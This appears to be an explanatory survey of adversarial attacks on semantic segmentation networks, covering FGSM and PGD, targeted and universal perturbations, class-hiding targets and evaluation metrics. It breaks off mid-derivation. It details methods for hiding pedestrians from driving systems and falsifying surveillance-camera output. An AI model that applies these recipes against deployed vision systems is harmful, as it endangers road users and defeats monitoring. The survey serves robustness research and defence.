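# Adapting adversarial attacks from image classification to dense prediction

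## Attacks on image classifiers and what changes when every pixel gets a prediction

An adversarial attack makes a machine-learning model give a wrong output by adding a small, deliberately computed change, called a perturbation, to its input. In images, the perturbation is often too faint for a person to notice. Researchers developed the standard methods on image classifiers, neural networks that give one label to a whole picture. Dense prediction models instead give an output at every pixel, which may be a distance from the camera, a motion vector or, in semantic segmentation, a class such as road, car or pedestrian. Most of the evidence on attacking dense models comes from segmentation.

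People who attack a dense prediction model, or test its robustness to attack, usually adapt a method designed for classifiers. The adaptation is nearly trivial in theory. Whether the adapted attack tests the model fairly is harder to determine and depends on details of both the attack and the network.

### The classifier attacks

A classifier learns by lowering a loss, normally the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Training uses the gradient of this loss with respect to the network's weights. The same software can compute the gradient with respect to the input image instead, and an attacker can read off from it, for each pixel value, whether a slight increase would push the loss up or down. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack of a single step, the fast gradient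 sign method (FGSM):

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its true class, $f(x)$ the network's output and $L$ the loss. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves by exactly $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. A budget of 8/255 lets each value move by eight steps on the 0 to 255 scale of ordinary image files.

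Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect of so small a change with a linear model. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ input values, with weights of average size $m$. Moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. The budget stays fixed while $n$ grows with the image, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels already has about 150,000 values. Random noise of the same strength does far less, because its contributions mostly cancel. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, FGSM with a quarter of the full brightness range as its budget gave one network an error rate of 89.4%. (That is a large budget, but people can still read the digits.)

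FGSM needs only one backward pass through the network. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) accordingly describes it as a method built for speed, not for finding the smallest harmful change. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single large step with many small ones:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\big)\big\}$$

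The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than the budget $\epsilon$, and the attacker recomputes the gradient at every step, so the attack can change direction as the gradient changes. After each step, clipping keeps every pixel value within $\epsilon$ of the original and between 0 and 255.

This is essentially projected gradient descent (PGD), and it became the standard test under that name. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave the main argument for trusting it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and the final losses clustered without outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses. If so, a classifier that withstands PGD should withstand gradient attacks in general.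 The argument also depends on a larger loss making a wrong label more likely, which Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) explain in *SegPGD* is true when each image has one label.

Both methods as written are untargeted. They lower the probability of the true class and leave open which wrong class takes its place. On ImageNet, a photograph collection with many breeds of dog among its classes, the outcome may be one sled dog mistaken for another. Kurakin and colleagues wanted more interesting mistakes, so they picked the class that the network considered least likely for the image, $y_{LL}$, and moved towards it:

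$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{\epsilon}\big\{x_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y_{LL})\big)\big\}$$

The sign changes from plus to minus because the attacker now lowers the loss for a chosen class instead of raising the loss for the true one. The formula works with any target class, not only the least likely one, which made the method attractive for segmentation.

In tests of the Inception v3 classifier on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, FGSM roughly halved accuracy even at the smallest perturbation budgets, and raising the budget to 32/255 added little. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) puts the error rate under FGSM at around 63 to 69% across that range. The least-likely class method turned most correct classifications into errors even at small budgets.

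All of these attacks need the gradient, and therefore access to the model's weights, which is called white-box access. An attacker without the weights has black-box access and can still compute a perturbation on another model and rely on its transferability, the degree to which it also fools the target model, or can query the target model and observe its outputs. Black-box attacks are usually weaker, so testing only against them overestimates a model's robustness. For example, the defended CIFAR-10 classifier of Mądry and colleagues kept 64% accuracy against black-box attacks but 46% against the strongest white-box attacks.

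### What a segmentation network puts out

A classifier with $K$ classes turns an image into $K$ scores and picks the highest. A segmentation network does this at every pixel. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, write it as a function from an image of $w \times h$ pixels to an array of size $w \times h \times K$. At pixel $(i,j)$ the array has a vector $u_{ij}$ of $K$ scores, and the predicted class is

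$$m_{ij} = \arg\max_{k} u_{ijk}.$$

Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes photographed from cars, has 19 classes, and researchers often shrink its images to 1024 by 512 pixels. A segmentation network then makes 524,288 predictions per image, based on close to ten million scores. Croce and colleagues estimate that an attack has to change 100,000 or more of these decisions. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, describe classification, segmentation and detection in terms of the targets an attacker has. A classifier has one target, the whole image, while a segmentation network has one per pixel and an object detector has one per proposed box.

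Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, showed how to get such an array from an ordinary classifier. They took networks trained on ImageNet, including the 16-layer VGG, removed the final classifying layer and converted the remaining fully connected layers to convolutions, which apply the same weights at every position. The converted network accepts an image of any size and returns a grid of feature vectors instead of a single vector. An added layer turns each vector into 21 scores, one for each Pascal VOC class including background. The grid has only one cell for every 32 pixels in each direction, so a last stage enlarges it to the size of the image by interpolation. Extra connections bring finer detail from the early layers into that stage, which sharpens the outlines.

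The encoder condenses the image into a coarse grid of features, and the decoder works back up to full resolution. Most later networks keep this division even where the components have changed. Transformers, whose attention layers let distant parts of an image influence one another, have taken the lead, according to *An Efficient Semantic Segmentation Decoder for In-Car or Distributed Applications* (2025). *I-Segmenter* (2025) describes two of them. SegFormer joins a transformer encoder to a small decoder of plain layers. Segmenter uses a transformer for both parts, and its decoder matches a learned vector for each class against the encoder's features. The network in *Glass Segmentation with Fusion of Learned and General Visual Features* (2026) uses a different decoder, Mask2Former, which predicts a set of masks along with class probabilities. The network still converts these into a score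 per class at each position, enlarges the scores to image size and takes the highest, so the attacker faces the same kind of array as in 2014.

Designs do differ in how much of the image affects each output. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, define the receptive field as the region of the input that a unit depends on, and explain that dense prediction needs a large one, since a small patch of grey could be road, wall or sky. In the VGG version of the network by Long and colleagues, the field is 404 pixels wide and the grid cells lie 32 pixels apart. Two neighbouring cells therefore share about 92% of their input, and a pixel near the middle of a large image lies in the receptive fields of some 160 cells. The practical overlap is smaller, because Luo and colleagues found that influence falls off from the centre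 of the field roughly along a bell curve, so the effective field covers only a fraction of the theoretical one. An attacker who changes one input pixel still changes the scores of many output pixels.

### The direct adaptation

Segmentation networks usually train on cross-entropy too, with one term for each pixel. The direct adaptation takes that training loss as it stands. It replaces the classifier's single loss by the average over all $N$ pixels,

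$$L_{seg}(f(x), y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(x)_i, y_i\big),$$

where $y$ is now a map of true labels and $y_i$ the label at pixel $i$. Everything else in the attack stays as it was. An untargeted PGD step becomes

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_{seg}(f(x_t), y)\big)\big\}.$$

The perturbation still has the shape of the image, and the budget still limits each pixel value separately. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) bases its attacks on a loss averaged over pixels. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) remarks that the single-label formulation "naturally generalises" to segmentation. The least-likely class method also carries over, but the attacker must now supply a complete target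 map, with a false label for every pixel.

The change adds little computation. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so one backward pass collects the contributions of all half a million pixels. Summing and averaging the pixel losses give the same result, because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, which does not depend on the scale of the loss.

Some papers kept the classification attack's settings as well as its formula. Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, and Arnab and colleagues both used the step size of one pixel level from Kurakin and colleagues. They also kept the rule for the number of steps, which is the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ in pixel levels. At a budget of 8/255, this gives ten steps. The rule was a heuristic for attacking a classifier, meant to give the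 attack just enough steps to reach the edge of the budget while limiting computation. For comparison, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, run every segmentation attack in their experiments for 300 steps.

### Why the early and the later findings disagree

Early attacks on segmentation worked well. Fischer and colleagues made most pedestrians vanish from the predicted maps of street scenes and concluded that existing classifier attacks "can be easily transferred" to segmentation. The usual segmentation score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), divides the number of correctly labelled pixels in each class by the number of pixels that belong to that class or are predicted as it, then averages the results over classes. Xie and colleagues cut an undefended network's mIoU on Pascal VOC from 65.5% to 4.1%. When they randomly shuffled the perturbation before adding it, the score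 stayed at 65.5%, so the damage came from the computed pattern, not the amount of noise. Their method differed slightly from the direct adaptation because it left flipped pixels, those whose predictions the attack had already made wrong, out of the sum.

In later work, by contrast, Croce and colleagues report that existing attacks, including methods newer and stronger than the plain average, "severely overestimate" the robustness of segmentation models. Matyasko and colleagues also blame the early attacks for a mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers.

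The two sets of findings concern different questions. The 2017 papers were mostly about whether harmful perturbations exist for segmentation networks, which a single successful attack is enough to show. A robustness test is meant to estimate how much accuracy a model would keep under the worst perturbation within the budget. An attack gives only an upper bound on that accuracy, and a weak attack gives a bound that is too high.

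Figures from Matyasko and colleagues show that PGD with the averaged loss is enough to reveal that an undefended model is vulnerable, but can make an adversarially trained model look more robust than it is. On Cityscapes, at a budget of 1/255, it cut an undefended PSPNet's pixel accuracy, the share of pixels given the correct class, from 95.3% to 3.9%, while their own attack cut it to 0.0%. A Pascal VOC model that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on attacked images, kept 53.1% accuracy at 12/255 under the averaged loss but only 30.7% under their attack, with the same number of steps. The averaged loss is less effective here because it keeps trying to increase the error on pixels that are already misclassified.

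In dense prediction, all the outputs share a single perturbation, and Metzen and colleagues point out that an attacker cannot choose it separately for each pixel's prediction because the receptive fields overlap. Success is also a matter of degree, since an attack may flip the predictions for 5% of the pixels, for 95%, or only for those that show a pedestrian. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) criticizes existing attacks for ignoring how the parts of a scene relate to one another. Some dense models predict depth or motion instead of classes, so there is no true-class probability from which to compute a cross-entropy.

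## Choosing the false output: from one target class to a target map

For a targeted attack on a segmentation network, the attacker must specify a whole target map $y^{tar}$ rather than one false class. This map replaces the least likely class $y_{LL}$ in the targeted update, with $L_{seg}$ as the loss.

The update can be computed for any target map of the right size, sensible or not. But some maps are much harder to make the network output than others, because one perturbation has to produce all the labels at once. Relabelling a few thousand pedestrian pixels is a different task from replacing the labels of a whole street scene, so success rates on the two are not comparable.

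In *The Attack Generator*, Assion, Schlicht and colleagues (2019) sort the options by the attacker's goal: causing as many errors as possible, producing one fixed output for every image, removing a class, or changing the size or position of objects.

### Errors with no scene in mind

An untargeted attack needs no target map, since any wrong class will do. This makes it suitable for testing how much accuracy a model can keep, because the attack doesn't have to steer pixels towards a particular wrong answer. It also works on recent networks without defences. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports that Mask2Former appeared slightly more robust than other networks after 20 steps of PGD, but after 40 steps at a budget of 2/255, its mIoU on ADE20K, a dataset of varied indoor and outdoor scenes, was 0.35%, compared with 3.8% for SegFormer.

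*Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models* (Chen, Wang and Crandall, 2021) points out that the damage is often easy to spot in the output. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) found that under an untargeted iterative attack, the network often predicted only a few classes, with low uncertainty over large connected areas, so the damage is not always scattered in small patches.

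The simplest targeted choice is to apply the least-likely rule separately at each pixel. Maag and colleagues describe the resulting predictions as unrealistic and completely broken. In *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2021), Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues tried this rule on ICNet, a fast network suited to driving. On Cityscapes, the single-step version lowered mIoU more than the iterative one, the reverse of what Kurakin and colleagues had found for classifiers. Arnab and colleagues had seen the same on Cityscapes but not on Pascal VOC, and suspected that the dataset was the cause.

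In their DAG attack, Xie and colleagues relabelled the scene using a random permutation of the classes. For example, every road pixel might become sky and every car pixel vegetation. The target map keeps the outlines of the original regions, and every label in it is wrong as long as the permutation maps no class to itself.

The target map most similar to a classifier attack assigns one false class to every pixel. The attack then has to remove the outlines between regions as well as change their labels. But a street scene already contains a lot of road, so if the target is road everywhere, part of the output matches it before the attack starts. *Query-Only Prompt-Agnostic Attacks on Visual In-Context Learning* (2026) applies a partial version to models that learn a task from an example in the prompt and output their segmentation as a coloured picture. The attack lowers the mean squared distance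 between the output colours in the foreground region and the background colour, so the objects fade out. A variant for models that give each object its own colour pulls all these colours towards a shared one.

### A fixed false scene

A *static target* is one map that serves for every image. Metzen and colleagues had a fixed camera in mind, for instance one watching a jewellery shop. The attacker saves the network's prediction from a quiet moment $t_0$ and uses it as the target for all later frames:

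$$y^{tar}_t = y^{pred}_{t_0} \quad \text{for all } t > t_0$$

If the attack succeeds, the segmentation shows no sign of a burglary. On a moving car, the saved map would soon stop matching the view, so Bär and colleagues limit the method to stationary situations.

The target map does not have to resemble the scene. Xiao et al. (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, attacked street images with target maps they named "Kitty", "Pure" and "Scene". Liang and Pun (2026), in *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, used a map of eight blocks, which raised a problem that classifier attacks do not have.

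Some of the stronger classifier attacks average gradients over randomly resized, rotated or shuffled copies of the image, so that the perturbation depends less on the details of one model. The target class stays the same for every copy, but a target map has to be transformed along with the image. If the attacker rotates only the image, the loss at each pixel pushes the prediction towards a label meant for another part of the scene. Liang and Pun tested targeted attacks of this kind on DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes, with white-box access, a budget of 16/255 and 200 steps. The attacks failed almost completely until the map was moved with the image. The same mismatch also weakened untargeted attacks, but less. In their tests at 10/255, moving the true labels with the image lowered the average mIoU remaining after the attack on Cityscapes from 24.5% to 11.3%.

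Street scenes also resemble one another, which makes it hard to measure the success of an attack with a static target. Maag and colleagues used the segmentation of one Cityscapes training image as the target for attacks on five networks, and only around half of the pixels were mislabelled. They suggest this is because the true and target scenes both had street and buildings in many of the same places. Even a perfect attack would leave those pixels correctly labelled. Counting the pixels that match the target map avoids this problem, but that count is already well above zero before the attack begins.

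### Hiding one class

A *dynamic target* keeps the network's output for each scene but removes one class. Metzen and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants to hide all pedestrians from an emergency braking system. The attacker also wants to avoid suspicion, so the rest of the segmentation should look the way a person monitoring the system expects.

To build the map, the attacker runs the network on the unaltered image and collects the set $I_o$ of all pixels where it predicts the class to hide. Pixels outside the set keep their predicted labels. Each pixel inside takes the label of the nearest pixel outside:

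$$y^{tar}_i = \begin{cases} y^{pred}_i & \text{if } i \notin I_o \\ y^{pred}_{j(i)} & \text{if } i \in I_o \end{cases} \qquad j(i) = \arg\min_{j \notin I_o} d(i,j)$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the straight-line distance between two pixels. In the small grid below, B stands for building, S for sidewalk, R for road and P for person.

```
Prediction       Target map
B B B B B B      B B B B B B
B B P P B B      B B B B B B
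S S P P R R      S S S R R R
S S P P R R      S S S R R R
```

The top two person pixels become building because the pixels directly above and beside them are building. Lower down, the left column takes the label of the adjacent sidewalk and the right column that of the adjacent road, so the two surfaces meet in the middle of where the person stood. For a larger person, the labels spread inwards from the outline in the same way. The attacker does not know what was behind the pedestrian, but the filling only has to be plausible. Bär and colleagues used this method to remove pedestrians and cars from ICNet's output with a perturbation budget of 10/255, and judged it a good estimate of the covered regions.

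The construction starts from the network's prediction rather than the true labels, for two reasons. An attacker with the model can always run it, whereas nobody has labelled the frames that a camera is recording. Fischer and colleagues also wanted to fool the network relative to what it actually predicts. If the network mistakes a wall for a building, a target built from the true labels would make the attack correct that mistake, which uses up budget and changes a part of the output that was supposed to stay the same. Starting from the prediction also means that "pedestrian pixels hidden" is a share of what the network detected, not of the people in the street, because a pedestrian the network had already missed is not in $I_o$.

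Recent attacks use the model's own output in the same way, even when they have no full target map. *Query-Only Prompt-Agnostic Attacks on Visual In-Context Learning* extracts the foreground from the clean prediction without true labels. *SegPAR* (Song et al., 2026) measures the damage to each class as changes from the model's initial prediction.

Fischer and colleagues tested class hiding on FCN-8s, the most detailed version of the network by Long and colleagues, which had an mIoU of 55.5% on Cityscapes. They computed a separate perturbation for each validation image, using the least-likely class method with the dynamic target in place of the least likely class. With the perturbation limited to about 10/255, for which their rule gave 12 steps, the attack hid over 85% of the person pixels and preserved over 97% of the background.

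They then kept only the part of each perturbation that lay on people. In the example they show, most of the person pixels still vanished. Across the validation set, the restricted noise hid fewer person pixels than the full perturbation at small budgets but caught up at larger ones, and it left the background intact even at small budgets. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the noise on the people matters most, which fits Luo and colleagues' finding that an output depends mainly on nearby input. The experiment probably understates what noise confined to people can do, because the attack computed each perturbation for the whole image before the cut.

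An output that looks normal to a person can still be detected statistically. Maag and colleagues trained detectors on measures of the network's uncertainty, such as the entropy of the class probabilities at each pixel. Against class-hiding attacks on DeepLabv3+, the detectors reached areas under the ROC curve between 80 and 100%, where guessing gives 50%. This is better than one might expect, because few pixels change in such an attack.

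### Moving, resizing and inserting objects

The attacker can enlarge a class instead of removing it by changing the filling rule slightly. Assion and colleagues give the pixels next to a pedestrian the pedestrian label, and they show an ICNet prediction with an enlarged pedestrian at a budget of 15/255. They call such targets "confusing". Shrinking a pedestrian would be more dangerous, since a smaller figure seems farther away.

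Chen and colleagues designed attacks that make objects vanish into their surroundings, embed false labels or move objects, while leaving the other labels unchanged. They report relatively high success rates on the driving datasets Cityscapes, Mapillary and BDD100K.

Backdoor attacks, the subject of *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) and *RePAIR* (2026), can also turn one class into another. The attacker tampers with the model's training, typically by adding altered images to the data, so that the trained model relabels a chosen class whenever a trigger appears in the picture. The outcome may resemble a dynamic target, but an adversarial perturbation needs no access to the training and works on an unaltered model.

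### One perturbation for every image

Fischer and colleagues computed a new perturbation for each picture, which is hard to do for a camera that delivers 20 frames a second. Metzen and colleagues looked for *universal* perturbations, single patterns that work on any image, including images the attacker has never seen. They average the gradient over $m$ training images, each with its own target map, and update one shared perturbation $\Xi$:

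$$\Xi_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{\epsilon}\Big\{\Xi_n - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_x L_{seg}\big(f(x^{(k)} + \Xi_n),\, y^{tar,k}\big)\Big)\Big\}$$

Clipping here keeps every entry of $\Xi$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The method needs no true labels, because the target maps come from the network's predictions or from a map the attacker chose. The attacker can therefore use any collection of street photographs for training.

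It was not obvious that such a pattern would exist, because one perturbation has to produce the target label at half a million pixels on thousands of different backgrounds. For the static target, Metzen and colleagues took the segmentation of an arbitrary Cityscapes scene and trained the perturbation on all 2,975 training images, in 60 steps, against an FCN-8s with an mIoU of 64.8%. On unseen images, the share of pixels that matched the false scene rose from 60.9% at a budget of 2/255 to 96.3% at 20/255. Training images scored at most about two percentage points higher, so overfitting was not a problem. Ordinary overlap between street scenes presumably explains some of the 60.9%, but it cannot account for values above 90%.

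The perturbation looks like a faint drawing of the target scene. Buildings and fences, for example, appear as mostly horizontal and vertical edges. When Metzen and colleagues fed the network the perturbation alone, the prediction strongly resembled the target map. They suspect that the attack exploits the network's tolerance of changes in contrast. This tolerance, normally useful, would let a weak pattern outweigh the much stronger structures of the real scene.

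Hiding pedestrians with a universal perturbation is a less uniform task because they appear in different places in each image. Only about 1,700 training images contain pedestrians, while a perturbation of 1024 by 512 pixels in three colours has about 1.6 million adjustable values. Metzen and colleagues found that it hid nearly all pedestrian pixels on the training images but fewer on new ones, a sign of overfitting. To reduce this, they optimized a smaller tile, repeated it across the image and also averaged the gradient over the copies. A tile of 512 by 512 pixels fits twice into the image, which halves the number of adjustable values. Smaller tiles hid still more pedestrians on unseen images but preserved less of the background.

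The table gives the results on unseen images. The static attack used no tiles, and the dynamic attack used tiles of 512 by 512 pixels and a weighted loss.

| Budget | Static target: pixels matching the false scene | Dynamic target: pedestrian pixels hidden | Dynamic target: background preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 60.9% | 34% | 94% |
| 5/255 | 80.3% | 81% | 85% |
| 10/255 | 91.0% | 92% | 86% |
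| 20/255 | 96.3% | 93% | 87% |

The dynamic attack hardly improved when the budget rose from 10/255 to 20/255. It had already hidden all pedestrian pixels in the training images at 10/255, so the larger budget could help only with the background.

The perturbations also worked on CamVid, another street dataset, without further training. The static attack made 78% of pixels match its target, and the dynamic attack hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels while preserving 79.6% of the background. On a second network, the static perturbation severely corrupted the prediction but did not produce the target scene. Universal perturbations are also effective on newer models that segment whatever a user specifies by point, box or text. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) reports large drops in mIoU on these models from perturbations trained on a single dataset.

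### Weighing what to hide against what to keep

The dynamic target requires the attack to change the labels of some pixels and preserve the labels of the rest, and these two groups differ greatly in size. If pedestrians cover 1% of an image, the averaged loss has 99 background terms for every pedestrian term. The background terms are small at first because those pixels already have their target labels. But receptive fields overlap, so a perturbation strong enough to change the pedestrians' labels also disturbs the predictions around them, and the many background terms then counteract the change. Cross-entropy makes this worse by rewarding extra confidence at pixels that already have their target labels, so Metzen and colleagues set the loss to zero at pixels that have reached the target with more than 75% confidence.

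That cutoff was not enough. Metzen and colleagues therefore split the loss in two and added a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1:

$$L^{\omega} = \frac{1}{N}\Big\{\omega \sum_{i \in I_o} L\big(f(x)_i, y^{tar}_i\big) + (1-\omega)\sum_{i \notin I_o} L\big(f(x)_i, y^{tar}_i\big)\Big\}$$

With $\omega = 1$ the attack optimizes only for hiding, and with $\omega = 0$ only for preserving. A value of 0.5 gives the ordinary average, apart from a constant factor that the sign function removes. In the example with 1% pedestrians, $\omega = 0.99$ gives both groups the same total weight, and $\omega = 0.9999$ gives the pedestrians about a hundred times the weight of everything else.

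| $\omega$ | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background preserved |
|---|---|---|
| none | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% |

These results are again on unseen images, at a budget of 10/255. Without the weight, the attack left most pedestrians visible because it concentrated on the background. Metzen and colleagues settled on a weight of 0.9999, but the damage to the background is greater than it looks from the percentages. If pedestrians cover 1% of the image, hiding 92% of them changes the predicted class of fewer than 5,000 pixels, while losing 14% of the background changes more than 70,000. Metzen and colleagues concede that the patchy segmentation would probably raise suspicion on closer inspection.

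Class imbalance does not always require such an extreme weight. Fischer and colleagues hid over 85% of person pixels with no weight, and when Metzen and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each image, they hid people and preserved the rest of the output almost perfectly. A universal perturbation probably has less capacity to do both. A perturbation for a single image can put its noise where the people are, but a universal one has to work wherever people may appear, so the same pixel values have to serve both aims.

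A physical patch also has limited capacity because it covers only a small part of the view. In *SwitchPatch*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed patches that take effect only when a trigger, such as a traffic cone, is nearby. Their segmentation loss gives extra weight to the attacked object's area. Removing this weight cut the success rate from 83.1% to 10.7% on SegFormer and from 83.0% to 8.5% on SETR, both transformers, but only from 90.3% to 87.8% on the convolutional DeepLabV3. An attacker who carries over an unweighted loss from classification could therefore conclude that a transformer is robust when the attack failed because of the loss.

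### Newer networks and simple defences

Maag and colleagues ran the static and dynamic universal attacks on three convolutional networks and two transformers, SETR and SegFormer. Across all the attacks in their study, the transformers were often harder to fool than the convolutional networks, SegFormer more so than SETR. The evidence is limited, especially for driving, where *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes the study of transformers' robustness as an open problem.

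The networks in these class-hiding and false-scene experiments had no adversarial training. The results show that an attacker with the weights can control an undefended model's output in detail, choosing which class disappears and what replaces it. The experiments did not test how much of this control an attacker would keep against a model trained to resist attack.

Bär and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning the input before it reaches ICNet. Non-local means replaces each pixel with an average over pixels that have similar surroundings, and image quilting rebuilds the picture from a library of a million small patches of clean images. Both restored part of the segmentation that the class-hiding attack had altered, and combining them worked best. But the attack computed its perturbation without accounting for the cleaning, and Bär and colleagues note that other researchers have broken similar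 defences by approximating the missing gradients.

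## Deciding how much damage counts as success

An attack on a classifier either changes the label or fails, but a segmentation network usually gets part of an image wrong before any attack and a larger part afterwards. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, argue that from a security point of view the network has failed if its output is mostly wrong, even if a few pixels are still right. But "mostly wrong" can be measured in several ways, and an attack that looks severe on one measure can look mild on another.

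### Pixel accuracy and mIoU

Pixel accuracy gives every pixel the same weight, while mIoU gives every class the same weight. In symbols, the IoU of a class $s$ is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_s = \frac{TP_s}{TP_s + FP_s + FN_s},$$

where $TP_s$ counts the pixels that correctly receive the class, $FP_s$ those that wrongly receive it, and $FN_s$ those that belong to it but receive another label.

Suppose an image has 90 road pixels and 10 person pixels, and the network labels all of them correctly. One attack makes the network label all 10 person pixels as road. Another makes it label 10 of the road pixels as person.

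| | Erasing people | Inventing people |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Road IoU | 90/100 = 90% | 80/90 = 89% |
| Person IoU | 0/10 = 0% | 10/20 = 50% |
| mIoU | 45% | 69% |

Both attacks flip ten pixels, so pixel accuracy is the same for both. The mIoU is much lower for the attack that erases the people, because their class has a tenth of the pixels but makes up half of the score. The drop would be just as large if the rare class were litter bins instead of people. Rony and colleagues object that mIoU is biased towards small regions and doesn't show how close an attack came to flipping every pixel. They instead measure the share of labelled pixels that are misclassified.

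Most attack papers still report mIoU, and Song and colleagues use no other metric for their erosion attack. This metric is an awkward objective for the attack itself because it changes in jumps as pixels switch class. Song et al. therefore have SegPAR maximize the share of pixels whose label differs from the network's prediction on the clean image, and they use the true labels only for the final evaluation. Under this objective, erasing people counts as much as adding people who aren't there, if the same number of pixels change.

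### Relative scores and class hiding

Networks also differ in how well they do before an attack. Arnab and colleagues therefore divided the IoU on attacked images by the IoU on clean ones, following a relative measure that Kurakin and colleagues had used for classifiers. Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt recommend the same kind of ratio in *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation* (2020). In the comparison by Arnab and colleagues, the ratio and the absolute IoU typically ranked the networks in the same order.

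The share of mIoU a model keeps under attack can make it look robust when its defence has lowered its clean score. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, tested a PSPNet trained only on attacked Cityscapes images. At a budget of 8/255, its mIoU fell from 31.2% to 20.3%, so it kept 65% of its clean score. A normally trained PSPNet scored 66.3% on clean images. In the extreme case, a network that labels every pixel as road would keep 100% of its score under any attack.

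*SegTrans* (2025) computes its "attack success rate" from the clean and attacked mIoU, whereas in classification the term usually means the share of images fooled. Its rate of 37.9% for PGD perturbations transferred from one network to another on Pascal VOC therefore measures a change in mIoU.

None of these scores suits an attack that hides one class. For such attacks, Metzen and colleagues report two numbers, the percentage of the class's pixels that are hidden and the percentage of the background that is preserved. In the example above, erasing the people scores 100% on both, while inventing people hides nobody and preserves 89% of the background. Both numbers are needed because either is easy to raise alone. An attack that turns a whole street scene into road hides every pedestrian, and an attack that does nothing preserves all of the background.

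The pair still measures pixels rather than pedestrians. If an attack hides 90% of the pedestrian pixels in an image of ten people, it may have removed nine of them from the prediction or reduced all ten to fragments. An emergency braking system might respond quite differently in the two cases.

### Why mIoU cannot be attacked one image at a time

The calculation above treated one image as the whole test set. Normally, researchers add up each class's true positives, false positives and false negatives over all test images before dividing.

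Suppose the test set contains a second image with 10 road pixels and 90 person pixels, all labelled correctly. After the attack erases the people in the first image, the road class has 100 true positives and 10 false positives, an IoU of 90.9%. The person class has 90 true positives and 10 false negatives, an IoU of 90%. The mIoU is 90.5%, even though the attack erased every person in the first image.

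The effect on mIoU of flipping a pixel's predicted class depends on the totals from all the other images, which change as the attacker perturbs them. Croce and colleagues call direct optimization of mIoU intractable for this reason. They had the same difficulty choosing among finished perturbations from several attacks. They could pick the most damaging perturbation for each image separately when the metric was pixel accuracy, but with mIoU every choice affects the value of the others, so they used a greedy search. It starts with the best single attack for the whole set, goes through the images in random order and switches an image to another attack whenever that lowers the overall mIoU. It typically settled after five to ten rounds.

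To get a loss that works on one image, Croce and colleagues replaced mIoU with an upper bound. Leaving the false positives out of the denominator can only make the fraction larger:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_s \le \frac{TP_s}{N_s} = \mathrm{Acc}_s, \qquad \text{with } N_s = TP_s + FN_s$$

Here $N_s$ is the number of pixels that truly belong to class $s$, and $\mathrm{Acc}_s$ is the share of them that the network labels correctly. The true labels fix $N_s$, so an attack can't change it. Averaging over the $K$ classes and splitting the true positives by image gives

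$$\mathrm{mIoU} \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s=1}^{K} \mathrm{Acc}_s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{s=1}^{K} \frac{TP_{si}}{N_s},$$

where $TP_{si}$ is the number of true positives of class $s$ in image $i$, and $I$ is the number of images. The right-hand side is a plain sum over images, so the attacker can lower each image's part separately. Every correctly labelled pixel contributes $1/N_s$, which leads to a class-balanced loss:

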